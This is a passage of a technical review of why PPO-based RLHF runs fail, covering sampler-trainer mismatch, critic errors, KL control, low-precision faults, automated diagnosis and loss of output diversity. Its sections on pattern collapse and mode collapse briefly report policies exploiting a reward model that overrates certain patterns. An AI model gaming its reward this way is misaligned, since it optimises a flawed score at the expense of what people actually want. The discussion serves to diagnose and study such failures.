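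A smaller learning rate slows all of training, so it would probably delay the failure somewhat whatever the cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried starting at the original rate and lowering it later. The average response length had jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 110. Halving the learning rate every 204 steps, down to a tenth of its starting value, kept the run stable and improved its best accuracy. Halving it every 250 steps only postponed the failure.

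On an 8-billion-parameter model, the length jumped at around step 90, and halving every 160 steps worked best. From these two models, Zhang and colleagues suggest halving at an interval of 1.8 times the step at which the length jumps. Two models are not much evidence for such a precise rule, and this jump may never occur in RLHF on short answers.

Their results also conflict with the idea that FP16 is a complete solution. Their FP16 run failed in much the same way as the bfloat16 run, and lowering the learning rate stabilized both. Qi and colleagues used different models and problems in most of their experiments, which may explain the disagreement. FP16 also reduces the initial gap without eliminating it, so some process might still amplify what remains.

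The two explanations are compatible. Rounding and routing create the gap, and changes in the weights can make it larger. The VeXact experiments show that removing the gap can save a run without changing the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues show that limiting the updates can also save a run, but they did not test their original learning rate with a zero-mismatch sampler, so we don't know whether it would still have caused trouble.

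### What to log during training

The program should save each token's log-probability when it samples the token, along with the version of the weights. It should then recompute the log-probability with the trainer before the first update. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) lists several measurements that verl makes from these pairs. The documentation page swift's *training inference mismatch*, from another training library, adds the effective sample size, which falls below 1 when a few weights dominate:

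effective sample size = (mean of k)² / (mean of k²)

| Measurement | Value without mismatch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of log q − log p_old | 0 | A few bad tokens in a large batch |
| Mean of k², minus 1 | 0 | Tokens with very small k |
| Effective sample size | 1 | Tokens with very small k |
| Largest absolute value of q − p_old | 0 | Many small differences in the same direction |

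If 99 tokens have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 40, the effective sample size is 0.11. If that token has a ratio of 0.025 instead, the effective sample size is 0.99, which looks healthy even though the two programs still disagree by a factor of 40. Logging the largest difference and the number of responses with a difference above 0.4, as Xiao and colleagues did, is therefore useful. A fixed alarm level may not work for every model, because Qi and colleagues saw differences of about 0.9 near the start of training. An increase over the run's early values is more informative. Both verl and swift can log these measurements without changing the training.

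### Comparing the engines on fixed text

A comparison on fixed text avoids the randomness of sampling. Yu and colleagues' method is practical to copy:

1. Save the token IDs of a few hundred responses, and load the same checkpoint into both engines.
2. Choose some positions in each response. They used 24 positions in each of 250 responses.
3. Run the trainer on the saved text and record its probabilities for the next token at each position.
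4. Give the inference engine the same text up to that position, ask for one more token, and record its probabilities. They turned off prefix caching, which reuses earlier calculations.
5. Compare the log-probabilities, including the largest differences. For a mixture-of-experts model, compare the chosen experts too.

The measurement took about eight minutes on four A100 GPUs. It is best repeated with 32-bit numbers in both engines. Rounding differences should then shrink greatly, but a wrong temperature or position number will cause about the same error. Repeating the test on a later checkpoint shows whether the gap has grown during training.

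This test does not exactly reproduce normal generation, because the inference engine processes the earlier text all at once instead of generating it token by token. The log-probabilities saved from real responses are therefore still necessary.

### Telling mismatch from stale weights

A sampler has stale weights if the trainer has updated the policy since the sampler last copied it. Many systems allow this so that neither program has to wait for the other. As Marek and Ryabinin note, a single long response may contain tokens from several versions of the model.

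We can separate the mismatch between the two programs from the effect of stale weights by running the trainer with the old weights that the sampler used. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.40 with version 10 of the weights, and the trainer gives it 0.38 with version 10 and 0.25 with version 14. The mismatch ratio is 0.38/0.40 = 0.95 and the ratio from the weight change is 0.25/0.38 = 0.66, so most of the difference comes from stale weights. Comparing the sampler's probability only with the trainer's probability at version 14 would give 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 and leave the cause unclear.

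Another useful test is to change how often the sampler copies the weights, as *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) does to control staleness in its experiments. If copying the weights before every batch nearly eliminates the difference, staleness was the main cause. Any remaining difference comes from the engines or from a faulty copy. If the sampler has stopped receiving new weights, the difference will grow after every update, but the fixed-text test will show only the normal gap because it loads the same checkpoint into both engines.

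Copying the weights to the sampling program more often fixes staleness but not rounding differences. PPO's clipping can help with stale weights if the ratio uses the right old probabilities, but it does not remove a difference that exists before the first update.

To find out whether mismatch caused a failure, we can restart from a checkpoint saved before the reward fell and run the sampler in 32-bit precision or with a zero-mismatch engine. The prompts, learning rate and other settings should stay the same, and the runs with the original and modified samplers each need several seeds. If the reward still falls after the measured gap has nearly vanished, mismatch is probably not the main cause.

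## Instability: critic error, growing KL and sudden drops in reward

A training run is unstable when its measurements swing widely or drop suddenly by more than ordinary sampling noise would explain. For example, the scores from Huang and colleagues' largest reward model had a standard deviation of about 1.9, so the average over a batch of 512 responses has a standard error of 0.08. A fall of 0.1 between two batches would therefore be normal, but a fall of 1 would not.

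In a slow run, the reward barely rises, and the KL, response length and critic's loss barely change. A policy can also learn the wrong thing stably, so that its reward rises smoothly while independent ratings, from people or a model not used in training, don't improve. These cases need different remedies. Halving the learning rate may stabilize an unstable run, but it makes a slow run slower and only delays a policy from learning the wrong thing.

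### How a critic error spreads

A common explanation of instability starts with errors in the critic. Suppose the true advantages in a batch have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the critic's errors add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.9. The estimated advantages then have a standard deviation of about 0.95. Whitening divides both the true advantages and the noise by this number, so the true advantages still make up only 10% of the variance. The update is about as large as it would be with a good critic, but most of it is noise.

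The policy therefore moves without improving, so the KL grows but the reward does not. The next batch contains responses that are worse, or at least unlike those the critic learned from, so the critic's errors grow and the following update is noisier still. PPO's clipping slows the drift in each round but does not stop it over many batches.

A larger batch reduces the effect of random errors, because they partly cancel across tokens, but it doesn't remove an error that consistently favors certain tokens, such as those that bring a response closer to its end.

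The loop can also start with the policy. If the learning rate is too high, the policy may change faster than the critic can follow, and the critic's loss will rise even though the critic was fine to begin with. The order in which the curves moved is therefore more informative than the fact that they moved together.

### Sudden drops and a restarted critic

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied how RLHF makes a language model lose earlier abilities such as translation in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. While trying to tune PPO in TRL, they found that the policy would suddenly refuse to answer prompts or reply with incomplete sentences. The warning signs were a shorter average response, broken-off sentences in random samples, and a sudden drop in reward from which the run did not recover.

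The final settings were a learning rate of 0.000001, a batch size of 512 and two passes over each batch. Batches of 128 and 2,048 were both unstable. With β between 0.05 and 0.3, a weaker KL penalty led to a higher final reward, as the theory predicts. Below 0.05, the policy broke down before it reached its best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. This pattern held across more than 20 runs.

The critic's loss rose sharply before the reward fell, or at the same time. A rise beforehand is some evidence that the critic caused the fall, but a simultaneous rise is much weaker evidence, because any sudden fall in reward makes the critic's old predictions wrong. Lin and colleagues tried higher, lower and changing learning rates for the critic, and none helped much.

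They then tried restarting after a failure, using the policy from three iterations earlier and a new critic, which they trained alone for one iteration before updating the policy again. Training still failed easily after another 10 to 20 iterations, but the policy reached a much higher reward first. This is consistent with the critic being a problem, but the restart also gave the policy a fresh set of responses and an earlier starting point, so we can't tell how much the new critic contributed.

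Even with their final settings, Lin and colleagues ran three seeds and kept the best model. This is a reasonable way to get a usable model, but the best result reveals little about how reliable the training is. If half of all runs failed, at least one of three would still succeed 87.5% of the time. If final rewards were normally distributed, the best of three would average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

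### The *Secrets of RLHF* ablations

Zheng and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that add or remove one part of a method to see what it does, on many of PPO's usual additions. They tested these on a seven-billion-parameter Chinese model, with 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. To save time, they used a random subset of their data and stopped the runs once they had seen enough to compare them.

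| Change to plain PPO | Result |
|---|---|
| Divide rewards by a running standard deviation | Training followed the same course as before |
| Normalize rewards and clip them to ±0.3 | Stable at first, but the measurements kept drifting upward |
| Normalize and clip advantages | Similar to clipping rewards, but harder to tune |
| Change the clipping limit on the probability ratio | Little effect |
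| Add a KL penalty with β = 0.05 | Lasting stability |
| Train the critic before the policy | Steadier training |
| Start the policy without supervised fine-tuning | Severe loss of language ability |

The KL penalty mattered most for long runs. Anthropic had earlier used a β of 0.001 and seen no significant effect. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since 0.001 is 50 times weaker than 0.05, and the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is multiplied by ten, β must be too, to keep the same balance between reward and penalty. So it may be a coincidence that Lin and colleagues' lowest workable value was also 0.05.

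Clipping the critic's loss worked together with reward scaling, and normalizing and clipping worked for rewards and advantages. But changes to the advantages and to the critic's loss interfered with each other. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, could also stabilize training. However, a 10% change in its clipping limit made a run fail, so Zheng and colleagues preferred the KL penalty.

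The final recipe, PPO-max, combined normalized and clipped rewards, the KL penalty, a pretrained critic and several smaller changes. Training remained stable for 10,000 steps. Because the recipe changed many things at once, that run can't show which of them were necessary, though the ablations suggest that the KL penalty was.

Much of what Zheng and colleagues wanted to prevent falls outside the definition of instability used here. In their plain PPO run, the curves were smooth even though the policy wasn't improving, and the responses grew longer and more predictable. They recommend watching the KL, the response length and the perplexity, which measures how uncertain the policy is about each next token. These measurements changed sharply when the reward and the human ratings diverged. Lin and colleagues saw responses get shorter instead, so an alarm on response length should trigger on a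 change in either direction.

Both studies are from 2023, and their exact settings are a poor guide to current models and libraries. Later work has examined the critic much more closely, mostly because of problems using PPO on long mathematical solutions.

### Why PPO failed at long reasoning

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A program scored each final answer +1 or −1, and there was no KL penalty. With the usual PPO settings, responses quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell from the start. The "collapse" in the title is a performance drop in the terms used here.

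The answer checker's score did not depend on length, so the cause had to be in the advantages. Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages by token position and found that they were higher for earlier tokens. They traced this to the common practice of initializing the critic from the reward model. A reward model is trained to score finished responses, and it tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. The critic's prediction therefore rises as a response grows, even if the chance of a correct answer has not changed.

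If the critic's prediction rises by 0.01 at every token, each one-step estimate δₜ is too high by 0.01. With λ = 0.95, these errors add up to 0.199 for a token with 100 such rises ahead of it, but only 0.045 for a token with five.

A bonus that every possible token at a position would receive does not change the policy on average, since raising all the options equally favors none of them. The harm comes from differences between tokens. If the only reward R comes at the end, γ is 1, and there are n tokens from t to the end, we can write the advantage as

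Aₜ = (1 − λ)(Vₜ₊₁ + λVₜ₊₂ + … + λⁿ⁻²Vₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + λⁿ⁻¹R − Vₜ

With λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens left, the real reward has a weight of only 0.6%, and the critic's later predictions make up the other 99.4%. If one token leads to text that the critic rates 0.2 higher throughout, its advantage is about 0.2 higher, even when both responses earn the same final reward. A critic that rates complete-looking text higher would therefore give higher advantages to tokens that finish the response quickly. This is probably why the responses got shorter, although Yuan and colleagues explain it more loosely as a preference for early tokens.

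### Two changes to the critic

Their first remedy was to train the critic on responses from a fixed policy before PPO began, and the length drop disappeared. In one comparison, accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

Yuan and colleagues' second remedy was to set λ to 1 for the critic's target, while keeping a lower value for the policy's advantages to reduce noise. Many programs train the critic toward Aₜ + Vₜ, which equals the actual sum of rewards only when λ = 1. The difference is small in the three-token example from the first section, where the target for the comma would be 0.3551 instead of 0.361, but it is large in a long response. A reward passed back through 1,000 tokens at λ = 0.95 has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the critic's targets for early tokens come almost entirely from its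 own predictions. Yuan and colleagues call the combined method VC-PPO.

| Run with an 8,000-token context | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 1 | 29.4% |

The paper's introduction reports a gain from 5.6 to 49.0, but this compares PPO at 8,000 tokens with VC-PPO at 16,000. At 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%.

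The evidence for critic pretraining is stronger than the evidence for the separate λ. Yuan and colleagues list a run without the separate λ at 29.4%, but its AIME and general science scores are identical to those of the run with λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic, so it appears to be the same run. If so, it shows that the policy benefits from a λ below 1. To show that the critic needs a λ of 1, they would have to compare VC-PPO with a run that has a pretrained critic and uses λ = 0.95 for both.

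Zheng and colleagues had found that it hardly mattered whether the critic started from the reward model or the supervised model. That seems to contradict the 2025 result, but they trained on dialogue and used a KL penalty, which may have kept the policy close to its starting point while the critic improved. Errors also build up less in shorter responses. Both groups found that pretraining the critic helped. A quick test for any project is to plot the critic's average prediction by token position on the first batch and compare it with the average reward those responses received.

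### Critics that miss the turning points

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) also identifies the critic as a weak point, but found that critic pretraining and a critic λ of 1 were insufficient even when used together. It instead has the critic write out its reasoning before estimating the value.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, directly measured a remaining problem that they call value flattening. They took unfinished mathematical solutions from a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, sampled many continuations from each point, and recorded how often the continuations reached the right answer. This success rate often changed sharply between two nearby points, for example after a mistake, while the critic's prediction barely moved or sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

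They give two reasons. With λ = 1 and a single final reward, every token in a response has the same target. For each response, the critic's loss can then be split into two parts:

average of (Vₜ − R)² = (average V − R)² + variance of V within the response

Suppose the reward is 1 and the critic predicts 0.2 early on and 0.8 later. The mean squared error is 0.34, with 0.25 from the error of the average prediction and 0.09 from the variance of the predictions. Predicting 0.5 both times removes the variance and lowers the loss to 0.25. Neighboring tokens also share nearly all of their preceding text, so they produce almost the same gradient and push their predictions in the same direction.

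The variance term can't be the whole explanation. Given enough responses, the predictions that minimize squared error are the true success rates, however much those rates vary. The penalty on variation matters because training is finite and a flat prediction is easier to learn. In a simple maze game with known correct values, the critic's predictions became flatter and less accurate when the maze grew but the training settings stayed the same.

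Li and colleagues propose computing the critic's loss at only three well-separated points in each response. This reduced the squared error in the critic's within-response profile by 36% at 30% of the way through the response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. It also improved the trained policies at both model sizes they tested and made the updates vary less from one to the next.

Their measurement is useful for debugging, but it takes a lot of sampling. With 20 continuations, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.11, so a difference of 0.1 between two points could easily be noise. With 100 continuations, the standard error is 0.05. A few dozen carefully chosen points may be enough to see whether the critic's estimates follow large changes at all.

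Other groups have changed different parts of the critic. *Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the squared-error loss with a classification task. *S3AC* (2026) combines better critic initialization with further value learning during PPO, and reports experiments on models with up to 397 billion parameters. It also describes VAPO, an earlier method that adjusts λ to the response length. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) concludes that VC-PPO and VAPO show clear benefits from a learned critic on long reasoning tasks.

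This research mostly covers long solutions to problems with checkable answers. It shows that PPO did poorly on those tasks partly because of its usual settings. It is less clear how much the same changes help in RLHF on short answers.

### A KL controller that reacts slowly

β does not have to stay fixed during training. Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 method adjusts it after every batch to steer the KL toward a target. A common version of this adaptive controller is

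new β = β × [ 1 + clip(KL/target − 1, −0.2, 0.2) × n/H ]

where n is the number of responses in the batch and H, the horizon, controls how fast β can change. Suppose the KL is 12, the target is 6, the horizon is 10,000 and the batch has 512 responses. The KL is 100% above its target, but the clip function reduces this to 20%. The multiplier is

1 + 0.2 × 512/10,000 = 1.01024

so a β of 0.15 becomes 0.1515. A KL of 60 would produce the same 1% increase, as would any KL above 7.2. At that rate, β takes about 68 batches, or 35,000 responses, to double.

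The controller can therefore correct a slow drift but not a sudden jump. In Lin and colleagues' restarted runs, training failed again after 10 to 20 iterations. Over 20 batches, this controller would raise β by only 23%. A horizon of 1,000 would let β double in about seven batches, but β could also overshoot and constrain the policy too much after the KL has fallen. For sudden jumps, it is safer to stop training when the KL passes a set limit and save the last few batches for inspection.

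The controller is easy to unit test. The inputs above should give 1.01024, and a KL of exactly 6 should leave β unchanged. The test should also check whether the program sums the KL over a response or averages it over tokens. A total of 6 over a 50-token response is an average of 0.12 per token. If the program compared 0.12 with a target of 6, it would lower β by 1% after every batch and halve it in about 67 batches, even though the KL was on target.

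### Precision failures in small models

Small models are convenient for testing, but they can fail in ways that larger models don't. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) used PPO to train five models with 70 to 410 million parameters on three text datasets. The reward models were trained on artificial comparisons, in which the worse text was cut short, shuffled or taken from another example.

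In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, bfloat16 arithmetic produced probability ratios above a million during the first updates. Haque and colleagues attribute these ratios to subtracting two similar log-probabilities after rounding, and switched the whole PPO calculation to 32-bit numbers.

Rounding the two final log-probabilities cannot explain such large ratios. Between 8 and 16, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can change the difference between two log-probabilities by at most 0.0625 and the ratio by about 6%. A ratio of a million would require an error of 13.8 in that difference. The larger errors probably arose earlier in the calculation, or the policy had really moved. To find out, one could save a batch and recompute it with 32-bit numbers in one part of the program at a time.

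The probability ratio may also be a problem. The paper's formula divides by the supervised model's probability instead of the probability under the policy that sampled the batch. If the code follows the printed formula, clipping would discourage large departures from the supervised model throughout the run, and the ratio would grow during normal training.

Haque and colleagues also describe a failure that causes no instability. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices instead. Some combinations of software libraries marked these matrices as frozen too. The program sampled responses and computed losses as usual, but the policy never changed. They fixed this by merging the supervised model's matrices into its weights and attaching new trainable ones. The usual check that the weights change after an update would reveal the error.

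Their system also normalizes rewards and clips them at three standard deviations, skips a small batch if its average ratio exceeds 5, and restores the previous weights if any weight becomes infinite or NaN. Restoring the weights this way only addresses numerical breakdown. A policy that writes nonsense usually has finite weights, and the copy saved one step earlier would be almost as bad. Returning to a policy from three iterations earlier, as Lin and colleagues do, suits that situation better.

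All 15 combinations of model and text trained stably with these measures, but they were used together, so it's unclear which ones were needed. The policies improved on the supervised model only when that model was already fluent and the reward model could distinguish good text from bad. As a rule of thumb, Haque and colleagues suggest a perplexity below 20, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The smallest model had a perplexity of 51 on simple stories and 115 on Wikipedia articles. PPO also failed for Zheng and colleagues when they skipped supervised fine-tuning, which agrees with the finding that the policy must already be fluent.

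### Changing one thing at a time

When a run fails, it is more informative to restart from a checkpoint saved before the drop and change one thing than to lower the learning rate, raise β and replace the critic all at once. If several things change and the next run works, it is unclear which change helped. The checkpoint should include the policy, the critic and Adam's running averages, since resetting those averages is itself a change.

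The first restarts should change only the seed. If reward drops again in one of five such runs, a single modified run would avoid the drop 80% of the time even if the modification did nothing. If reward drops at about the same point in all five, one modified run without a drop is much stronger evidence that the modification helped.

| Suspected cause | What to look at before the drop | Single change to try |
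|---|---|---|
| Critic | Predictions by position, compared with actual rewards | Train only the critic for a few batches, then continue |
| Learning rate | Probability ratios and the share of clipped tokens | Halve the policy's learning rate |
| Weak KL penalty | A steady rise in KL over many batches | Raise β and hold it fixed |
| Low precision | Ratios on a saved batch, in 16-bit and 32-bit numbers | Run the PPO calculation with 32-bit numbers |

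If the sampler and the trainer are separate programs, their log-probability gap belongs on the list too.

Applying this method to Lin and colleagues' restart would require four versions, all starting from the same earlier policy: the old or new critic, each with or without a pause in policy updates. If the new critic helped only together with the pause, changing one thing at a time would miss the benefit. Zheng and colleagues' conflicting clipping methods are a real example of such an interaction. A practical compromise is to test single changes first, then combinations of the two or three that seem to matter.

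Sometimes researchers don't find the cause. In *LMRL Gym*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 with PPO on text games. In a maze game, performance improved for a while and then fell dramatically, and they wrote that they were uncertain why. Their critic was a single layer on top of the policy's own network, so a large critic error could have changed the policy's weights directly. Repeating the run with a separate network for the critic, and no other changes, would test whether this caused the drop.

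After the sudden drops in reward stop, the model may still fail to learn. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), which covers GRPO and related algorithms, includes several chapters on training models to fix software bugs. The chapter on runs SW2 to SW6, "The Stabilization Saga", is followed by one called "Stable but Not Learning". For runs whose reward is above zero but whose success rate stays flat, Verma recommends first checking whether the model can solve the task at all. If it can't, further changes to β or the learning rate are unlikely to help.

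### Automatic failure management

Reading curves and choosing the next experiment take time and experience, so some researchers have tried to automate this work. In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted 16 types of fault in training runs on arithmetic problems, including sudden jumps in reward, frozen updates, growing KL, and critic predictions that did not match the actual rewards. There were 768 faulty runs and 11 normal ones. Their system looks for unusual measurements, names the likely fault, and tries to repair it.

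The detection and diagnosis scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults the system catches. A perfect score is 100%. The hard faults were weaker or affected less of the run.

| Task | Easy faults | Hard faults |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that something is wrong | 87.96% | 73.88% |
| Name the type of fault | 85.51% | 42.16% |

Attempted repairs succeeded in 46.25% of cases.

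Detection works well enough on obvious faults to be useful as an alarm. It could work less well on real projects, because Zhang and colleagues kept only runs in which the planted fault produced its expected symptoms. This excluded faults with no visible symptoms, which are the hardest to find. Most runs also lasted only 20 to 40 training steps, too short for a slow drift in the KL to show. Eleven normal runs are too few to measure false alarms well. A detector that wrongly flagged 20% of normal runs would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of the 11.

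Several of the fault types are symptoms rather than causes. "KL explosion", for example, could result from a high learning rate, a weak KL penalty or a bad critic, and each needs a different fix. An automatic diagnosis is most useful for choosing which single change to test first.

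## Collapse: repeated patterns and lost diversity

Collapse is a large fall in the variety of a policy's whole responses, compared with the starting model given the same prompts and sampling settings. It can happen within a prompt, when repeated samples become nearly identical, or across prompts, when different questions get the same kind of answer. Collapse in this sense can be desirable, for example when a question has one correct answer and the policy always gives it.

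Many papers use "entropy collapse" for something narrower, a fall in token entropy toward zero. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

### Entropy, perplexity and variety

The entropy at one position is −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens. It is 0 if one token has all the probability, and it is log 2 (0.693) if two tokens have half each. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p over the tokens of a text.

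Suppose two policies each answer a request for a holiday idea in ten tokens. Policy A chooses between a beach trip and a museum trip with equal probability at the first token, and that choice determines the other nine. Policy B always suggests the beach, but chooses between two synonyms at each of the ten positions.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.069 | 0.693 |
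| Perplexity of its own responses | 1.07 | 2.00 |
| Possible responses | 2 | 1,024 |
| Different ideas | 2 | 1 |

If training turned A into B, the entropy would rise tenfold while the number of ideas fell by half.

Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. Suppose a policy's probabilities for two words shift from 0.5 each to 0.99 and 0.01. The perplexity of its own samples falls from 2 to 1.06, but the perplexity of a fixed human-written text that uses both words equally often rises from 2 to 10.

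Measures of whole responses can disagree too. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended chat prompts with RLOO, another algorithm without a critic. A score for varied wording rose from 0.413 to 0.514, while a score for varied meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.192. Anyone logging only the wording score would have concluded that training had made the model more diverse.

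### What the best possible policy looks like

To judge whether narrowing is a fault, it helps to know how narrow the policy should be. With r(y) as the reward model's score for a response y, PPO's KL-penalized objective for one prompt is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where the probabilities π(y) must sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation of the optimum. Adding a constant c for the constraint and setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

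r(y) − β ( log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] + 1 ) + c = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy therefore takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. For two responses a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

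Suppose the reference model finds both equally likely and a scores 0.5 higher.

| β | Odds of a against b | Probability of a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 to 1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% |

Under the formula used to train reward models, a small reward gap of 0.5 means that a labeler would prefer response a 62% of the time. At β = 1, the best policy reproduces this split. At β = 0.05, a common setting, the other response almost disappears, even though labelers would choose it 38% of the time. A correct program with an accurate reward model can therefore give nearly the same answer every time, and fixing bugs won't bring the variety back.

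*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because every response the reference model could produce keeps a nonzero probability. The probability does stay above zero, but one in 22,000 has little practical value. Even if all 512 responses in a batch were for this one prompt, b would appear about once in 43 batches.

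β also determines whether a better but rarer response can win. If the reference model makes a 1,000 times less likely than b, the odds at β = 0.05 are still 22 to 1 in favor of a. Above a β of about 0.072, b becomes the more likely response.

### When a run is narrower than its optimum

If two responses have equal scores, the exponential factor is 1, so the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between them for any β. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by asking a three-billion-parameter Qwen model for a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted. With the ordinary KL penalty, at several strengths between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one run ended with the model giving only one of the two answers.

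Most of them settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred. But the formula predicts that this preference will stay the same rather than become absolute. The reward was close to 1 in most runs, so the reward curve did not show the loss of diversity.

A small calculation suggests how this happens. Suppose a policy has one logit for each of three answers. Two are correct, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and the third is wrong, with a probability of 0.2. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.8. The gradient for each logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the first correct answer and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the second. The more common answer's logit therefore rises faster, although both answers are equally good. A weak KL penalty pulls the odds back toward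 the original 3 to 1 only slowly, and chance differences between batches can push them further away.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the model itself can contribute, because a real network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. Among the policies it can represent, those that answer correctly most often tend to concentrate on a few correct answers, and a small β favors these policies.

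GX-Chen and colleagues changed the reward to make variety part of the optimum. For each response above a quality threshold, they replace the score with

r(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

where z is the good response that the reference model finds most likely. Rarer good responses get a larger bonus, which exactly cancels the reference model's preference. Many of the runs with this reward gave 1 and 2 about equally often. The threshold has to be sensible, though, since the method spreads probability over everything above it.

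### Why the usual KL curve can miss lost answers

PPO's KL penalty averages over the policy's own samples, so answers that the policy no longer gives hardly affect it. The forward KL averages over the reference model's samples instead, so it grows when the policy stops giving answers that the reference model gives.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each.

| Policy's probabilities | Usual KL | Forward KL |
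|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.9999 and 0.0001 | 0.69 | 3.91 |

The usual KL cannot exceed 0.693 here, even if the second answer disappears completely, while the forward KL has no upper limit. In *ARMOR*'s (2026) experiments, a larger β greatly reduced the usual KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly.

Estimating the forward KL takes little compute. We can sample a few hundred responses from the reference model once, save them, and average log π_ref − log π over them at each checkpoint.

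### Pattern collapse in plain PPO

Zheng and colleagues called the failure of their plain PPO run "pattern collapse." The reward rose, but the responses became longer and more predictable, and people did not prefer them. The policy had settled into particular patterns that earned unusually high scores. The distribution of scores also developed a long tail, which the average does not show, so a histogram of the scores is worth logging.

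The formula for the best policy helps explain this. Without a KL penalty, β is 0, and the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The optimizer was moving in the direction its objective specified. The result was bad because the reward model overrated the pattern, which is a reward hacking problem.

Longer responses and lower perplexity don't by themselves identify a bad run. Every variant Zheng and colleagues tried showed similar changes early in training, including those that stayed stable later. They suggest that the reward model's preferences may cause these changes. With a KL penalty of 0.05, response quality improved substantially while the KL stayed close to zero, so a policy can improve without moving far from its starting point.

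### The wrong culprit in *Mysteries of mode collapse*

An influential 2022 essay, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, described repetition in OpenAI's model text-davinci-002. Asked "are bugs real?", the model gave almost the same noncommittal answer every time, often assigning more than 99% probability to a single token. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while the older model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. Even when a sentence in the middle of an answer was changed, the model often returned to the same ending.

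The original title also included "due to RLHF", but the author later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF. By then the author had discussed the behavior with dozens of people over several months, and none had objected. OpenAI had said only that it used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method.

A second weakness of the comparison is that text-davinci-002 probably came from code-davinci-002 rather than davinci, according to a footnote. The observations still stand, but we can't attribute a difference between two models to a particular training step unless one was trained from the other and we know the steps in between.

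The essay also describes a case in which training on a reward does seem to be the cause. OpenAI researchers accidentally trained a GPT model too far against a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories then turned into descriptions of wedding parties, whatever the prompt. The essay relays this as an anecdote from the researcher Paul Christiano.

### Measuring diversity before and after PPO

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the comparison that the essay lacked. They trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO at β = 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts from both versions and measured diversity in several ways:

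- The wording score counts distinct sequences of one to five words or tokens, with a correction for length.
- The meaning score is 1 minus the average similarity between numerical representations of the summaries.
- The logic score uses another model to count how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other.

For each measure, per-input diversity is the value computed over the 16 summaries of the same post, averaged over posts. Across-input diversity is the value computed over a set containing one summary from each post.

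PPO greatly reduced per-input diversity in wording and meaning but didn't meaningfully change the logic score. Across-input diversity fell much less. Kirk and colleagues also sampled 16 summaries from the supervised model and kept the one with the highest reward. This method uses the same reward model without PPO, and its across-input diversity in wording and meaning was at least as high as the supervised model's. The reward model alone therefore doesn't explain why across-input diversity fell under PPO.

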